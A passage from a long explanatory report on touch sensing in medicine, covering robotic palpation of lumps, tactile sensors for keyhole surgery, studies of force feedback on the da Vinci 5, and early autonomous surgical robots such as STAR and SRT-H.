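*F = (4/3) E\* √R · δ^(3/2)*

Here *F* is the force, *R* is the radius of the tip and *δ* is how deep the tip presses. *E\** is the effective elastic modulus, which describes the stiffness of the material itself. But the simpler ratio of force to distance also depends on the shape of the tip.

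Suppose a robot presses a tip of 5 mm radius 2 mm into tissue. With lengths in metres, the force in newtons is 4/3 × √0.005 × 0.002^(3/2), or about 0.00000843, multiplied by the tissue's effective modulus in newtons per square metre. For soft tissue with a modulus of 10 kilopascals (kPa), or 10,000 newtons per square metre, the force is about 0.08 N, roughly the weight of 9 grams. For tissue five times as stiff, at 50 kPa, it is 0.42 N. To tell the two apart, the robot has to detect a difference of about a third of a newton, which a good sensor can easily do.

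In practice the robot uses the formula the other way round, to get stiffness from force and depth:

*E\* = 3F / (4 √R · δ^(3/2))*

It therefore has to measure depth as well as force, which is why the volunteers in the silicone-ball experiment did much better when they could sense how far their finger had moved.

The formula is for a uniform, very thick, perfectly elastic material and a press that is shallow compared with the tip. A 2 mm press is not very shallow for a 5 mm tip, so the forces above are approximate even for a plain block of silicone.

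### Why a buried lump is hard to measure

Pressing mainly affects the tissue close to the tip. In the example, the tip touches a circle of radius *a = √(Rδ)*, or about 3.2 mm. In Hertz's solution, the stress at a depth *z* below the centre of that circle is the surface stress divided by *1 + z²/a²*. It falls to half the surface value at 3.2 mm, about 9% at 10 mm and 2% at 20 mm. A lump 10 mm down therefore barely changes the force on the tip, even if it is much harder than the tissue around it.

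The robot can sense deeper tissue by pressing harder or using a wider tip, but it then averages over a larger area, which blurs the edges of the lump. *Autonomous Ergodic Robotic Palpation for Elastic Mapping of Curved Soft Tissues* (2026) reports that small, deep and weakly contrasting lesions are hard to find by hand, and the same physics applies to a robot.

A press on the body compresses skin, fat and muscle together, and the formula gives a single number for the combined layers. Thin fat over a rib can therefore give the same reading as a lump, and a small, hard lump deep in the tissue can produce the same force as a larger, softer one near the surface. To tell such cases apart, a robot needs many presses at different places and depths, and straight presses may not be enough. *Action Augmentation of Tactile Perception for Soft-Body Palpation* (Scimeca, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) found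 in robotic experiments on soft phantoms that detecting hard inclusions required complex movements along several axes.

A patient's breathing can also distort the stiffness reading. Suppose the robot is set to press 2 mm into tissue of 10 kPa, but the abdomen rises 1 mm towards the tip during the press. The true depth is 3 mm and the force is 0.155 N. If the robot calculates stiffness from the intended depth of 2 mm, it will get 18 kPa. If the abdomen instead falls by 1 mm, it will get 3.5 kPa. These two readings of the same healthy tissue differ by a factor of five, as much as the soft and stiff tissues in the example. A camera that tracked the skin could correct some of this error, but not the error that arises when a patient tenses the muscles because the press hurts.

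Living tissue also resists more when pressed quickly, and it relaxes if the pressure continues. *Autonomous Robotic Tissue Palpation and Abnormalities Characterisation via Ergodic Exploration* (2026) therefore models tissue as viscoelastic, meaning partly springy and partly like a thick fluid, and describes this model as more accurate than a purely elastic one. The robot uses an ordinary force sensor, updates a stiffness map as it moves, and uses the map to decide where to press next.

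### Robots that feel for lumps from outside the body

A robot can learn from many presses on objects whose contents are known, instead of fitting a formula. Rimon, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Artificial Palpation*, made breast phantoms from silicone skin and a soft gel, with interchangeable parts containing lumps 8 to 14 mm wide. A robot arm pressed a pad with 30 small force sensors into each phantom at 110 places with a force of 3.8 N, making about 60,000 presses on some 550 combinations of parts.

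A neural network first learned to predict the pad's reading at one place from its readings at others. To do this well, it had to form some internal summary of what was inside the phantom. A second network, trained with MRI scans as the correct answers, turned that summary into a picture of the lump.

The picture placed the centre of the lump an average of 2.4 mm from its true position. The error was 5.3 mm for a network that used a simple force map, and 12.1 mm for guessing the average position every time. The picture was less reliable on size, with an average error of 23%, compared with 10.5% for another network that used the same force map.

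The researchers also asked 16 people to feel a phantom and judge whether someone had swapped its lump for a larger one. In 63 trials, the participants detected 62% of the swaps and reported a swap in 32% of the trials without one. The robot system, tested on the same phantoms, detected 82% and had a false alarm rate of 19%.

This is a good result, but the system had learned from tens of thousands of presses on phantoms of the same design, more practice than any participant could have had. Experienced breast examiners would be harder to outperform. The phantoms also lacked ducts, blood vessels and breathing motion, and Rimon and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to people.

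One of their side findings suggests that fine resolution matters less for palpation than one might expect. They first tried Digit, a camera-based sensor, but it performed poorly in the soft material. The pad that replaced it had almost a hundred times fewer sensing points per unit area than a human finger. They attribute Digit's poor performance to soft tissue spreading a force over a wide area, which leaves little fine detail for a camera to record. *TacEva* (2025) attributes the sharp images of GelSight sensors partly to thin, fairly stiff gels, and a stiff gel may dent too little against something as soft as a breast.

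*Dynamic Tactile Sensing System and Soft Actor Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used silicone breast phantoms. A Baxter robot, which has flexible joints to make it safe near people, learned to take tactile images of artificial lumps buried in the silicone, and the researchers compared its images with ones taken by human operators. The aim is to estimate a lump's size and stiffness, because cancers tend to be stiffer than benign tissue. Even with a perfect measurement, many patients would still need a scan or a biopsy, as they do after an examination by hand.

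New Atlas' *Robotic ‘finger’ could perform your next intimate physical exam* describes a soft robotic finger from the University of Science and Technology of China. The finger is 129 mm long and bends when air inflates chambers inside it. It senses touch and its own bending only through the electrical resistance and inductance at two terminals. In the laboratory, it searched a large area of model tissue and found model lumps, but it has not yet found a lump in a patient. Mounted on a robot arm, it also located the artery in a volunteer's wrist and measured the pulse, which was easier because the artery lies just under the skin and beats regularly.

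### Feeling for lumps through a surgical port

A sensor for keyhole surgery also has to be very small. The ports of a da Vinci robot typically take an instrument 8 mm wide, while the original GelSight is 35 mm square. *MiniTac* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensor 8 mm wide, with a membrane that changes colour when pressure deforms it. Its camera needs only plain white light to record the change, so the sensor doesn't need GelSight's bulky lighting.

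Researchers tested the MiniTac sensor on silicone phantoms that contained metal balls 2 to 10 mm wide, at depths of 1 to 7 mm. A simple classifier distinguished presses over a ball from presses on plain silicone with 100% accuracy. Surgeons then pressed the sensor 50 times on a piece of removed human tissue, and its results matched the surgeons' assessments every time.

Both perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. One test used metal, which is far harder than any tumour. In the tissue test, the surgeons had located the tumour by touch, so the result shows that the sensor matched their judgement, not that pathology would have confirmed it.

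Endoscopes need their cameras for navigation, but many tactile sensors block the view. Prince, Kim and colleagues (2026) solved this in *MVP-Tac* with a half-silvered membrane. With the internal lights off, the camera looks out through the membrane. With the lights on, it records patterns that stress produces in a layer of rubber. The sensor correctly identified which of five hardness levels a nodule had in 97% of presses when the nodule was exposed and in 92% when it lay under 2 mm of silicone. In a simulated colonoscopy, it mapped the wall of an artificial bowel by camera and then correctly graded the nodules it pressed.

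But the test presses came from the same 15 nodules as the training presses, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise individual nodules. The rubbers were also many times stiffer than the 50 kPa tissue in the Hertz example, at about 700 to 3,600 kPa by a standard conversion. The results therefore don't show whether the classifier could tell a 10 kPa lump from a 50 kPa one.

A 10 mm probe from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen is designed to be soft enough to follow the surface of an organ but stiff enough to push through to a buried lump. According to 刁 (2026), in the Chinese news report *科研人员开发出自适应变刚度视触觉机器人触诊系统*, the probe contains dyed liquid behind silicone membranes and stiffens up to 470-fold as it presses deeper. It reproduced surface texture as fine as 150 micrometres and outlined buried model tumours with a sensitivity above 0.92. On ex vivo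 pig liver, it distinguished surface scarring from hidden nodules.

Optical fibres can also sense force. A fine pattern written into the fibre reflects one wavelength of light, and strain shifts that wavelength. *Non-Imaging Optical Tactile Sensors for Robotics* describes a keyhole instrument with such a sensor at its tip, which could resolve forces of 1 to 2.5 mN. As the tip slid across pig liver ex vivo, the force reached 1.66 N over a simulated tumour and stayed between 0.40 and 0.63 N over normal tissue.

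One of these devices, a camera-based sensor with a replaceable 8 mm tip, has been tested inside a living body (Calandra, 2026, *MISTac*). It can detect forces as small as 24 mN. A program trained on the recordings identified the type of tissue with about 84% accuracy, well below the near-perfect scores on phantoms, although the tasks were different. The study covered usability and tissue type, but finding tumours during an operation remains a goal.

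### What makes sensors fail inside the body

Many surgical instruments have a wrist at the tip. Motors outside the patient move it by pulling cables that run through the shaft. The cables are always under tension and rub, so a force sensor in the shaft measures this tension and friction along with the force from the tissue. Leverage makes the problem worse, because the jaws are much longer than the radius of the pulleys that turn them. If a jaw were 20 mm long and its pulley had a radius of 3 mm, a sideways force of 1 N at the tip would add nearly 7 N of cable tension.

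Yang and colleagues put a commercial force sensor into the shaft of a da Vinci instrument and tightened the cables until the sensor registered about 8 N along the shaft. That force is more than 20 times the difference between soft and stiff tissue in the Hertz example. They then trained a neural network to estimate the force at the tip from the sensor reading, the motor torques and the joint positions. The normalised error was under 6%, less than half the smallest change a person would notice by hand.

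However, high cable tension sometimes pushed the sensor beyond its range. Forces along the shaft, such as those produced when a surgeon pokes tissue with the end of a straight instrument, were the hardest to measure. The sensor was also 1.6 mm wider than the instrument's shaft, which is acceptable on a bench but a problem in a port made to fit the shaft.

Engineers can avoid the cables by placing the sensor at the tip, but there it has to survive blood, heat and cleaning. Sterilisation can damage electronics, and temperature changes shift the readings of strain gauges, capacitive sensors and piezoelectric sensors. Surgeons also cut and seal tissue with electric current, which interferes with all three. Optical fibres largely avoid these problems, but the equipment to read them is more expensive. A sensor at the base of the instrument, outside the patient, is easier to sterilise, but it picks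 up friction from the whole shaft and from the port.

Soft materials also cause measurement errors. When Prince and colleagues loaded MVP-Tac five times, its estimates at the same true force differed by up to 0.67 N, although its average calibration error was only 0.05 N. The rubber recovers slowly after each press, so the next press starts from a slightly different shape. The researchers plan to replace the rubber with a softer gel and have not yet tested sterilisation or contact with body fluids. MiniTac's readings during pressing and release differed by up to 38% of the maximum depth. Soft layers also wear out long before the electronics beneath them, which is presumably why MISTac has a replaceable tip.

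Intuitive Surgical has built force sensing into its latest surgical robot, the da Vinci 5. But a single force measured at the tip of an instrument gives less information than the map of pressure that a fingertip provides.

### Estimating force from video

A robot could avoid these problems by estimating force from how tissue deforms on camera, which would work with older robots and put nothing new inside the patient. In *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the two-lens camera of a da Vinci research robot. Their software reconstructs the tissue in three dimensions, tracks 256 points on its surface, and passes their positions and speeds to a neural network that estimates the force and its direction.

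For training, the researchers pulled on the fingers of rubber gloves, and then on pig colon ex vivo, while a sensor under the material measured the true force. They then turned the material by 90 and 180 degrees and moved the camera. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.77 N for the gloves and 1.30 N for the colon. Describing each point relative to the tissue rather than the camera cut the error by more than half, so the method is less affected by a change of view than earlier ones.

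An error of 1.30 N is nearly four times the difference between soft and stiff tissue in the Hertz example. Force estimates this accurate might be used to warn a surgeon who is pulling dangerously hard, but they could not replace feeling for a lump with a finger. The colon data also covered only about three minutes and came from two samples of one piece of bowel. When the researchers applied the program to video of a human operation, no sensor measured the true force, so they could judge only whether the estimates looked plausible.

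More data would reduce the error, but video cannot determine force on its own, because it shows only how far tissue has moved and force also depends on stiffness. Scarred bowel may need twice the pull of healthy bowel to stretch by the same amount, and the two can look alike on camera. The program has to assume a stiffness based on the tissue it was trained on, so its estimates will be least accurate for diseased tissue, where the surgeon most needs them. Smoke, glare and instruments that block the view add more errors. Yang and colleagues point out that the estimates also cannot update faster than the camera, often 30 times a second.

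*Learning-based Force Sensing and Impedance Matching for Safe Haptic Feedback* (2026) describes another approach, which estimates the force from the robot's own motors and joints. This requires no camera or extra sensor, but friction in the cables again interferes with the estimate. Combining the methods seems more promising than relying on one, because cable friction does not affect the camera, and the motors can still provide an estimate when the camera's view is blocked.

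### Why there is no large shared store of touch data

The lack of touch data that Brooks pointed out extends to robotics laboratories. Most recorded demonstrations there omit touch because the sensors are expensive and wear out quickly. Zhang and Deng report that touch datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than video datasets.

Existing tactile data are hard to combine. Two cameras pointed at the same gallbladder produce similar pictures, but two tactile sensors may record different kinds of data, such as an image of a dented gel, a grid of pressures or a set of forces in three directions. Sensors of the same model can also differ. Engineers have to recalibrate magnetic sensors, which measure how a magnetised rubber skin deforms, every time they replace the skin. The same lump also gives different readings when the robot presses faster or from another angle.

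Zhang and Deng propose converting every sensor's output to a common format, a map of the forces at each point on the artificial skin. Laboratories could then pool their recordings, but the conversion would lose information about texture, vibration and temperature. That loss may matter little for finding lumps, though nobody has yet built a large collection of medical recordings this way.

In the breast phantom experiment, using only a quarter of the data raised the error in locating the lump from 2.4 to 6.1 mm. With half the data, the pictures scored 65 out of 100 for accuracy. Doubling only the presses raised the score to 73, and doubling only the MRI scans raised it about as much. But the full set of presses took more than 180 hours of robot time, at 20 minutes per phantom. Collecting as much data from patients would require hundreds of volunteers to lie still for 20 minutes each, and most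 of them would have no lump.

Zhang and Deng describe OmniTacTune, a method that leaves a camera-trained control program unchanged and adds a small network that uses touch to correct the robot's movements. After 40 to 80 minutes of trial and error on a real robot, success rates on tasks involving close contact rose from 5–40% to 85–100%. A surgical robot could practise like this on phantoms or removed tissue, but not on a patient, so it would have to learn the feel of living tissue some other way.

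## Controlled experiments on force feedback in robotic surgery

Researchers can switch a surgical robot's force feedback on and off while keeping the operator and the task the same, so they can measure what the feedback adds. In most of these experiments, people use less force when they can feel it. But most participants have been inexperienced and most tasks artificial, and studies of patients have not yet shown better recovery.

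### A meta-analysis of 56 papers

*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) pooled 56 papers with 768 participants. Each paper compared people using a teleoperated robot with and without haptic feedback. The tasks included pulling on tissue, stitching, inserting needles, threading catheters and feeling for lumps.

To combine results in newtons, seconds and millimetres, Bergholz and colleagues converted them to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between participants:

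*g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s*, where *J = 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1)*

*M₁* is the average without feedback, *M₂* the average with it, and *s* the standard deviation. *J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With two separate groups, *df* is the number of participants minus two. Suppose ten people without feedback pull with an average force of 3 N, ten others with feedback average 2 N, and the standard deviation is 1.2 N. The difference is 0.83 standard deviations, *J* is 0.96, and *g* is 0.80.

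In the table, a positive value means that people did better with feedback.

| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average force | 0.83 | 0.63 to 1.03 |
| Peak force | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.87 |
| Completion time | 0.83 | 0.57 to 1.09 |
| Accuracy | 1.50 | 1.07 to 1.92 |
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.24 to 1.35 |

If the measurements follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.83 means that the average operator with feedback uses less force than about 80% of operators without it. By convention, a *g* above 0.8 counts as a large effect. But *g* does not show the reduction in newtons or whether the tissue would have torn. People tend to perform alike on a simple bench task, so a modest change in force can produce a large *g*.

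Force feedback had less effect on applied force among people with more surgical experience. The effect size (*g*) was 0.98 among people with no surgical training, 0.68 among medically trained novices and 0.15 among experts, whose confidence interval (−0.18 to 0.47) included zero. Only the untrained group became significantly faster. Experts became more accurate, but that result comes from just two groups.

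The effect on force also varied by task. It was largest for threading catheters through blood vessels (1.72), where the operator has only a poor X-ray or MRI image for guidance, and smallest for cutting tissue (0.16). We would expect this pattern if a good view can partly replace touch.

The effect also depended on the type of feedback. Controls that pushed back against the hand had an effect of 0.96 on force, compared with 0.36 for devices that only pressed on the fingertips. Part of the benefit may therefore be mechanical, because when a control resists, the same hand effort moves the instrument less, whether or not the operator has learned anything about the tissue.

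About half the accuracy results came from virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that resist the operator's hand near a place marked in advance. They guide the operator but don't provide a sense of touch. However, accuracy improved at least as much in the experiments that returned real contact forces (1.76).

The meta-analysis has several possible sources of bias. Bergholz and colleagues had to drop 36 otherwise relevant papers that did not report enough data, and their quality criteria required only two participants per group. One paper supplied 24 of the 174 results. Operators can also usually tell when feedback is on, and may take more care because they know what the experiment is about.

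To check for publication bias, the researchers calculated that it would take 9,627 missing studies with no effect to make the results non-significant. This figure is valid only if the missing studies average zero, and the calculation does not test whether the published studies exaggerate the effect. The results also varied a lot between studies. For success rates, which mostly measured whether people identified tissue correctly by feeling it, the effect expected in a new experiment ranged from −1.36 to 2.96, so feedback could plausibly make performance worse.

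### Circles, puffed rice and stitches

In *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, Miller, Braun and colleagues (2020) tested 30 people who had never done keyhole or robotic surgery. Participants used a pencil lead attached to the robot's instrument to trace three dotted circles on a sheet of paper, pressing as gently as possible without losing contact. A sensor behind the paper measured the force. Each person did six rounds, some with feedback and some without, and the researchers randomised which condition came first.

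The median peak force was 6.43 N without force feedback and 3.57 N with it. With feedback, participants also finished slightly faster (32.8 seconds versus 37.3) and made fewer errors, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that feedback helps beginners press lightly when asked to. It may overstate the benefit, because everyone had practised with feedback on and had to adapt when it was turned off. They also watched a flat image, whereas a da Vinci gives a sense of depth. But they could see the pencil's shadow meet its tip and the paper give way, and those cues did not fully make up for the missing feedback.

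The second experiment used Saroa, a Japanese robot driven by compressed air. Saroa estimates its grip force from the air pressure in its cylinders and reproduces that force at the surgeon's controls, so it needs no sensor at the instrument tip. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023) had six physicians move 20 grains of puffed rice from one compartment to another. The average grip force was 2.14 N without feedback and 0.63 N with it. An electron microscope showed forceps marks on most of the grains handled without feedback and on none of those handled with it.

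All six physicians gripped more lightly with feedback. But one used only 0.65 N without it, about the group's average with feedback, so a light grip was possible by sight alone.

Four of the physicians then dissected lungs removed from pigs. When they separated the lobes, feedback reduced the average grip force from 2.98 to 1.58 N. Without feedback, the four physicians' averages were surprisingly close, between 2.90 and 3.08 N, perhaps because they were closing the controls fully and letting the robot determine the grip. Ueda and colleagues did not examine the lungs under a microscope for damage.

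Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, ran the most realistic of the three experiments, using the da Vinci 5. They recruited 29 surgeons who had done fewer than 50 robotic operations in the previous five years, and randomly assigned 15 to have feedback and 14 to go without. Each surgeon did seven stitching exercises four times. Five exercises used artificial materials, and two used ex vivo pig bladder and aorta. Feedback was off for everyone in the first round, to provide a baseline.

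The feedback group averaged 1.96 N of force and the other group 2.53 N. The feedback group also made half as many errors per exercise (0.44 against 0.88), mainly because they broke or frayed fewer stitches. They were faster on the pig tissue, taking 659 seconds on the bladder against the other group's 781, but not significantly faster overall. Raters scoring the stitching gave them better marks for avoiding tissue damage.

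Feedback may explain only a small part of the final 0.57 N gap in force between the groups, because the surgeons assigned to feedback already used 0.45 N less than the others in the baseline round. The error result is more convincing because the groups' error counts did not differ significantly at baseline. However, a coordinator counted the errors live, and nobody checked whether a second observer would have got the same count.

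Some of the researchers work for Intuitive, which makes the robot. The study also used one-sided significance tests, which make it easier to find a benefit and cannot detect harm. An independent repeat with two-sided tests and groups matched on baseline force would settle most of these doubts.

### How the da Vinci 5 returns force

The force-feedback instruments for the da Vinci 5 have strain gauges near the tip, which measure pushing and pulling in three directions. The instruments take about 1,000 readings a second, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe*. The console passes the force to the surgeon's hands as resistance in the controls, and the surgeon can set the feedback to off, low, medium or high. Since September 2025, the robot has also shown the force on a speedometer-like display called the Force Gauge (Intuitive, 2025).

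The instruments do not measure grip force or convey texture. According to Servais and colleagues, the smallest force that users typically notice through the controls is 0.5 N, which is more than the difference of about a third of a newton between the soft and stiff tissues in the earlier Hertz example. A surgeon might therefore feel that an instrument is pulling too hard, but probably could not find a small lump by feel.

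Intuitive (2024) announced US clearance of the robot and its optional force-feedback instruments on March 14, 2024, and said no other surgical system offered the technology. But *Device Name*, Benson and Burstein's review for a society of American surgeons, notes that the clearance application cited an earlier robot with force-feedback instruments, the Senhance.

Benson and Burstein report that 53 patients had operations with the new robot in a trial without a control group. More of them had to return to hospital with vaginal bleeding than patients treated with the previous model. Under the clearance, surgeons therefore must not use the force-feedback needle driver to stitch after removing the uterus or fibroids. Intuitive's *Important safety information* describes the risk as bleeding that requires readmission or further procedures.

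Nobody has shown that the feedback caused the bleeding. It may have done so because surgeons who could feel the tension pulled their stitches less tight. Servais and colleagues warn that too little force can leave sutures loose. If so, gentler surgery was worse for the patients. The trial was small, though, and comparisons with patients outside a trial are unreliable.

Not every use of the robot includes force feedback. In January 2026, Intuitive won US clearance for some heart operations using instruments without force feedback, according to the company's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures*.

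The robot received European clearance in July 2025 (Clarke, 2025), but the force-feedback instruments took longer. Intuitive announced their clearance on September 8, 2026, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). In October, *Revealed* (Macdonald, 2026) described the first British operation with them, on a man with a very large hernia at Guy's and St Thomas' in London.

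### Force and recovery in patients

The largest set of patient data comes from chest surgery. Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025), in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, analysed recordings of 444 operations by 73 American surgeons, who had previously performed a median of 592 da Vinci operations. The median force was 1.79 N with force feedback off, 1.67 N on the low setting, 1.45 N on medium and 1.32 N on high.

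The steady decline suggests a real effect, but the surgeons chose the settings themselves and may have used a high setting for delicate steps that needed little force anyway. The analysis, which Intuitive staff co-wrote, has no data on how the patients recovered. Ohio State University quotes Kneuertz as saying, "we're now working to correlate these improvements with patient outcomes."

*A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (2025) reports on recovery after 68 operations to remove part or all of the colon. One experienced surgeon performed them all, according to *Pilot study suggests robotic force feedback may reduce tissue trauma* (Moura, 2025). The surgeon used less force at higher feedback settings, but the setting made no significant difference to when patients' bowels started working again or how long they stayed in hospital.

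Feedback could still be useful. The patients' bowels recovered in 0.8 days on average and they went home after 1.4 days, which left little room for improvement. With only 68 patients spread across the settings, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026), in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, found lower peak forces with feedback on in 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert surgeon. For the instrument that pulled tissue taut for cutting, the median peak was 36 N with feedback off, 19 N on low and 10 N on medium. Practice may explain part of the drop, because the three operations without feedback were the surgeon's first with the new robot. The peaks are also hard to reconcile with Kneuertz and colleagues, who write that the system does not quantify forces above 6.5 N.

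None of Nishi's patients were injured by rough handling during surgery, at any setting. The surgeon avoided the high setting because the resistance felt too strong to pull against smoothly. In a conference report, Madamba (2026) writes that urologists at Mount Sinai in New York also tended to use the low setting, and describes low blood loss and encouraging early recovery.

Surgical Robotics Technology lists conference posters from 2026 that relate force to recovery or compare the da Vinci 5 with its predecessor. But the new robot has more than 150 changes besides force feedback, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Researchers would have to use the same model for all patients and randomise whether feedback is on or off.

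Intuitive's own follow-up study is observational rather than a controlled experiment. It began in May 2025 and covers 200 patients, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *A Study to Understand the Utility of the Force Feedback Instruments*. A Mayo Clinic study of trainees may be more informative about learning. It will compare how often the supervising surgeon has to step in during real operations, according to Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Haptic Feedback In Colorectal Robotic Surgery*.

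### Does less force mean fewer injuries?

There is little evidence that pulling less hard injures fewer patients. The best support comes from an experiment on dogs that Kneuertz and colleagues cite. Researchers using the Saroa robot found that grips above 2 N damaged the lung and liver more than other organs. In Ueda's experiment, force feedback lowered the average grip on pig lung from above 2 N to below it.

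Kneuertz and colleagues also compare the forces measured in their patients with the 2 N threshold, and note that feedback on medium or high generally kept the average below it. That comparison does not work, because the dog experiment measured grip and the da Vinci 5 measures only push and pull, and an instrument can crush tissue between its jaws without pulling on it.

An experiment on one pig suggests that the bowel can tolerate more force. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* (Tatanis, Natsos and colleagues, 2023) tested one robotic and three hand-held graspers by clamping the pig's bowel at full force for five minutes. The robotic grasper's range is 6 to 20 N. All four instruments caused inflammation, but none caused damage that looked irreversible. However, the researchers removed the bowel straight away, so they could not have seen a hole that opened days later.

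Tissue injury also depends on more than force. Tatanis and colleagues cite studies in which graspers with smoother, more rounded surfaces did less damage and slipping made damage worse. A surgeon who grips too lightly may therefore lose hold of the bowel and tear it.

A trial to test whether force feedback reduces injuries would have to be very large because injuries are rare. According to Tatanis and colleagues, instruments injure the bowel in about 0.8% of keyhole operations, not counting injuries from making the entry holes. If feedback halved that rate to 0.4%, a trial would need about 5,800 patients in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a halving of perforations alone, from 0.2% to 0.1%, would require about 23,500 in each group.

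Surgeons don't yet know what force to aim for. *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, a 2026 report on two operations with the da Vinci 5, states that it has no validated thresholds and no evidence that any of the robot's measurements reflect surgical quality.

### Reading force from the screen

By 2023, surgeons had done more than 10 million robotic operations, according to Ueda and colleagues, almost all without force feedback. The surgeons judged force by watching the tissue, and by the teleoperation argument, the camera image must have been good enough for them to complete those operations.

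Bergholz and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Hagen and others, who argued that visual cues can replace touch and that even beginners can use them. A detailed three-dimensional view may give surgeons the illusion of feeling the tissue. The meta-analysis supports their argument for experts, who used about the same force with or without feedback, but not for novices, who used clearly less force with it.

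Visual cues to force fail in predictable situations. Kneuertz and colleagues note that a steady pull is hard to judge by eye because taut tissue stops moving. Stiff tissue barely deforms until the force is high. Surgeons also cannot see what an instrument is doing outside the camera's view. Many mechanical injuries to the bowel happen there, according to Tatanis and colleagues. In a long operation, one robotic arm may hold an organ aside for an hour while the surgeon works elsewhere. Force feedback or a simple alarm seems most likely to prevent injuries in such situations.

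### From novices to experts and machines

The da Vinci 5 recordings suggest that experts may benefit more than the meta-analysis implies. Kneuertz's surgeons were very experienced, yet they used about a quarter less force with feedback on the high setting than with it off. Kneuertz and colleagues also describe a bench test of the same robot by 28 surgeons of varying experience. On the high setting, their peak force fell by 36% when holding tissue aside, 41% when dissecting and 55% when stitching.

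The kind of feedback may partly explain the difference. Six papers in the meta-analysis reported experts' force separately, and three of them tested devices that press on the fingertips, the type of feedback with the weakest effect. The da Vinci 5 resists the surgeon's whole hand, which would reduce force at any level of experience. Experts may not need the reduction, however, since they may already have been working within safe limits.

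These results apply only partly to autonomous robots. Such a robot would not benefit from resistance in the controls, but its program could use the force measurements more directly than a person can. For example, it could stop pulling at a fixed limit, much as Saroa can cap its grip at 6 N. Someone would have to choose that limit, and it would probably need to differ for lung, bowel and a stitch that must hold.

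It is also unclear whether a program that works from video resembles an expert or a novice. Experts can do without force feedback because they have learned what dangerous tension looks like. A program trained on their operations might learn the same cues, but ordinary surgical video does not record force. The da Vinci 5 records force alongside video and instrument motion, and Intuitive plans to use all three to develop AI, according to Surgical Robotics Technology. These recordings could supply some of the touch data that Brooks found missing, although only for pushing and pulling.

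## Laboratory and animal experiments on robots that operate by themselves

Robots can now carry out short parts of an operation with no surgeon at the controls, but mostly on phantoms and removed animal organs. These experiments test the limits of AI in physical action more directly than teleoperated surgery does, because a program has to interpret the scene and choose every movement. Almost all the programs work from camera images and the robot's record of its own position, without a sense of touch.

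### STAR and the preset plan

The best-known early system is STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which stitches two ends of bowel together. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, the 2016 version did this in a live pig, but through a large incision and with a lot of human guidance. In 2022 a newer version did it by keyhole surgery in four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the robot's stitches were more consistent in size and spacing than expert surgeons' under the same controlled conditions.

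STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. The marks removed much of the need to recognise anatomy. STAR therefore showed that a machine can stitch living bowel very evenly once somebody has prepared the surgical site.

Most newer systems use imitation learning instead. A person performs a task many times by teleoperation while the robot records camera images and its own movements. A neural network then learns to use the current image to predict what the person would do next. Nobody has to write rules for finding a duct, but the network may fail in situations the recordings do not cover.

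### How SRT-H clips and cuts

SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, learned part of a gallbladder removal this way. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it completed that part without human intervention on all eight removed pig gallbladders they tested it on, none of which had appeared in its training data.

The robot had to clip and cut the two tubes that hold the gallbladder in place, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The researchers divided this into 17 tasks. The robot first grasped the neck of the gallbladder and pulled it to expose the tubes. It put three clips on the left tube, usually the duct, and returned to its starting position after each one. It then cut the tube, returned again, and repeated the sequence on the right tube.

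*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, about 18,300 recordings from 34 pig gallbladders, totalling 20 hours. Two research assistants made the recordings on a da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci that laboratories can control with their own software. Neither assistant was a clinician, but a surgical resident had trained both.

The assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, so that they could record each task many times on one organ. They made a real cut only in the last repetition, and the researchers edited the other recordings to add the closing movement. The robot therefore learned to cut mainly from recordings without a real cut. These can teach it where to put the scissors but not how the tissue resists the blades, and the dataset contains no force measurements.

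In about 5,200 of the recordings, the assistant deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, for example after a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

SRT-H uses two neural networks. The first, a high-level planner, selects the current task and outputs it as a verbal instruction. It also checks for errors and, if it finds one, replaces the task instruction with a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second, a low-level controller, converts the instruction into movements. Videos on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once until the planner redirects it to one. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a surgeon could also correct the robot by speaking to it.

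People did some of the hardest work before SRT-H started. In the protocol Hansen's team describes, a person cleared away tissue until both tubes were plainly visible, a stage called the critical view of safety. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A third robotic arm held the organ upright and still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. A person also had to reload the clips and change the instruments.

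For the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, reaching the critical view would probably be the most dangerous stage, because her swollen tissue would bleed and move as she breathed. SRT-H is still an advance on STAR, because the robot found its own targets on organs that were new to it and corrected its mistakes. But the result applies to a stage when the anatomy is already clear.

### What eight successes out of eight can show

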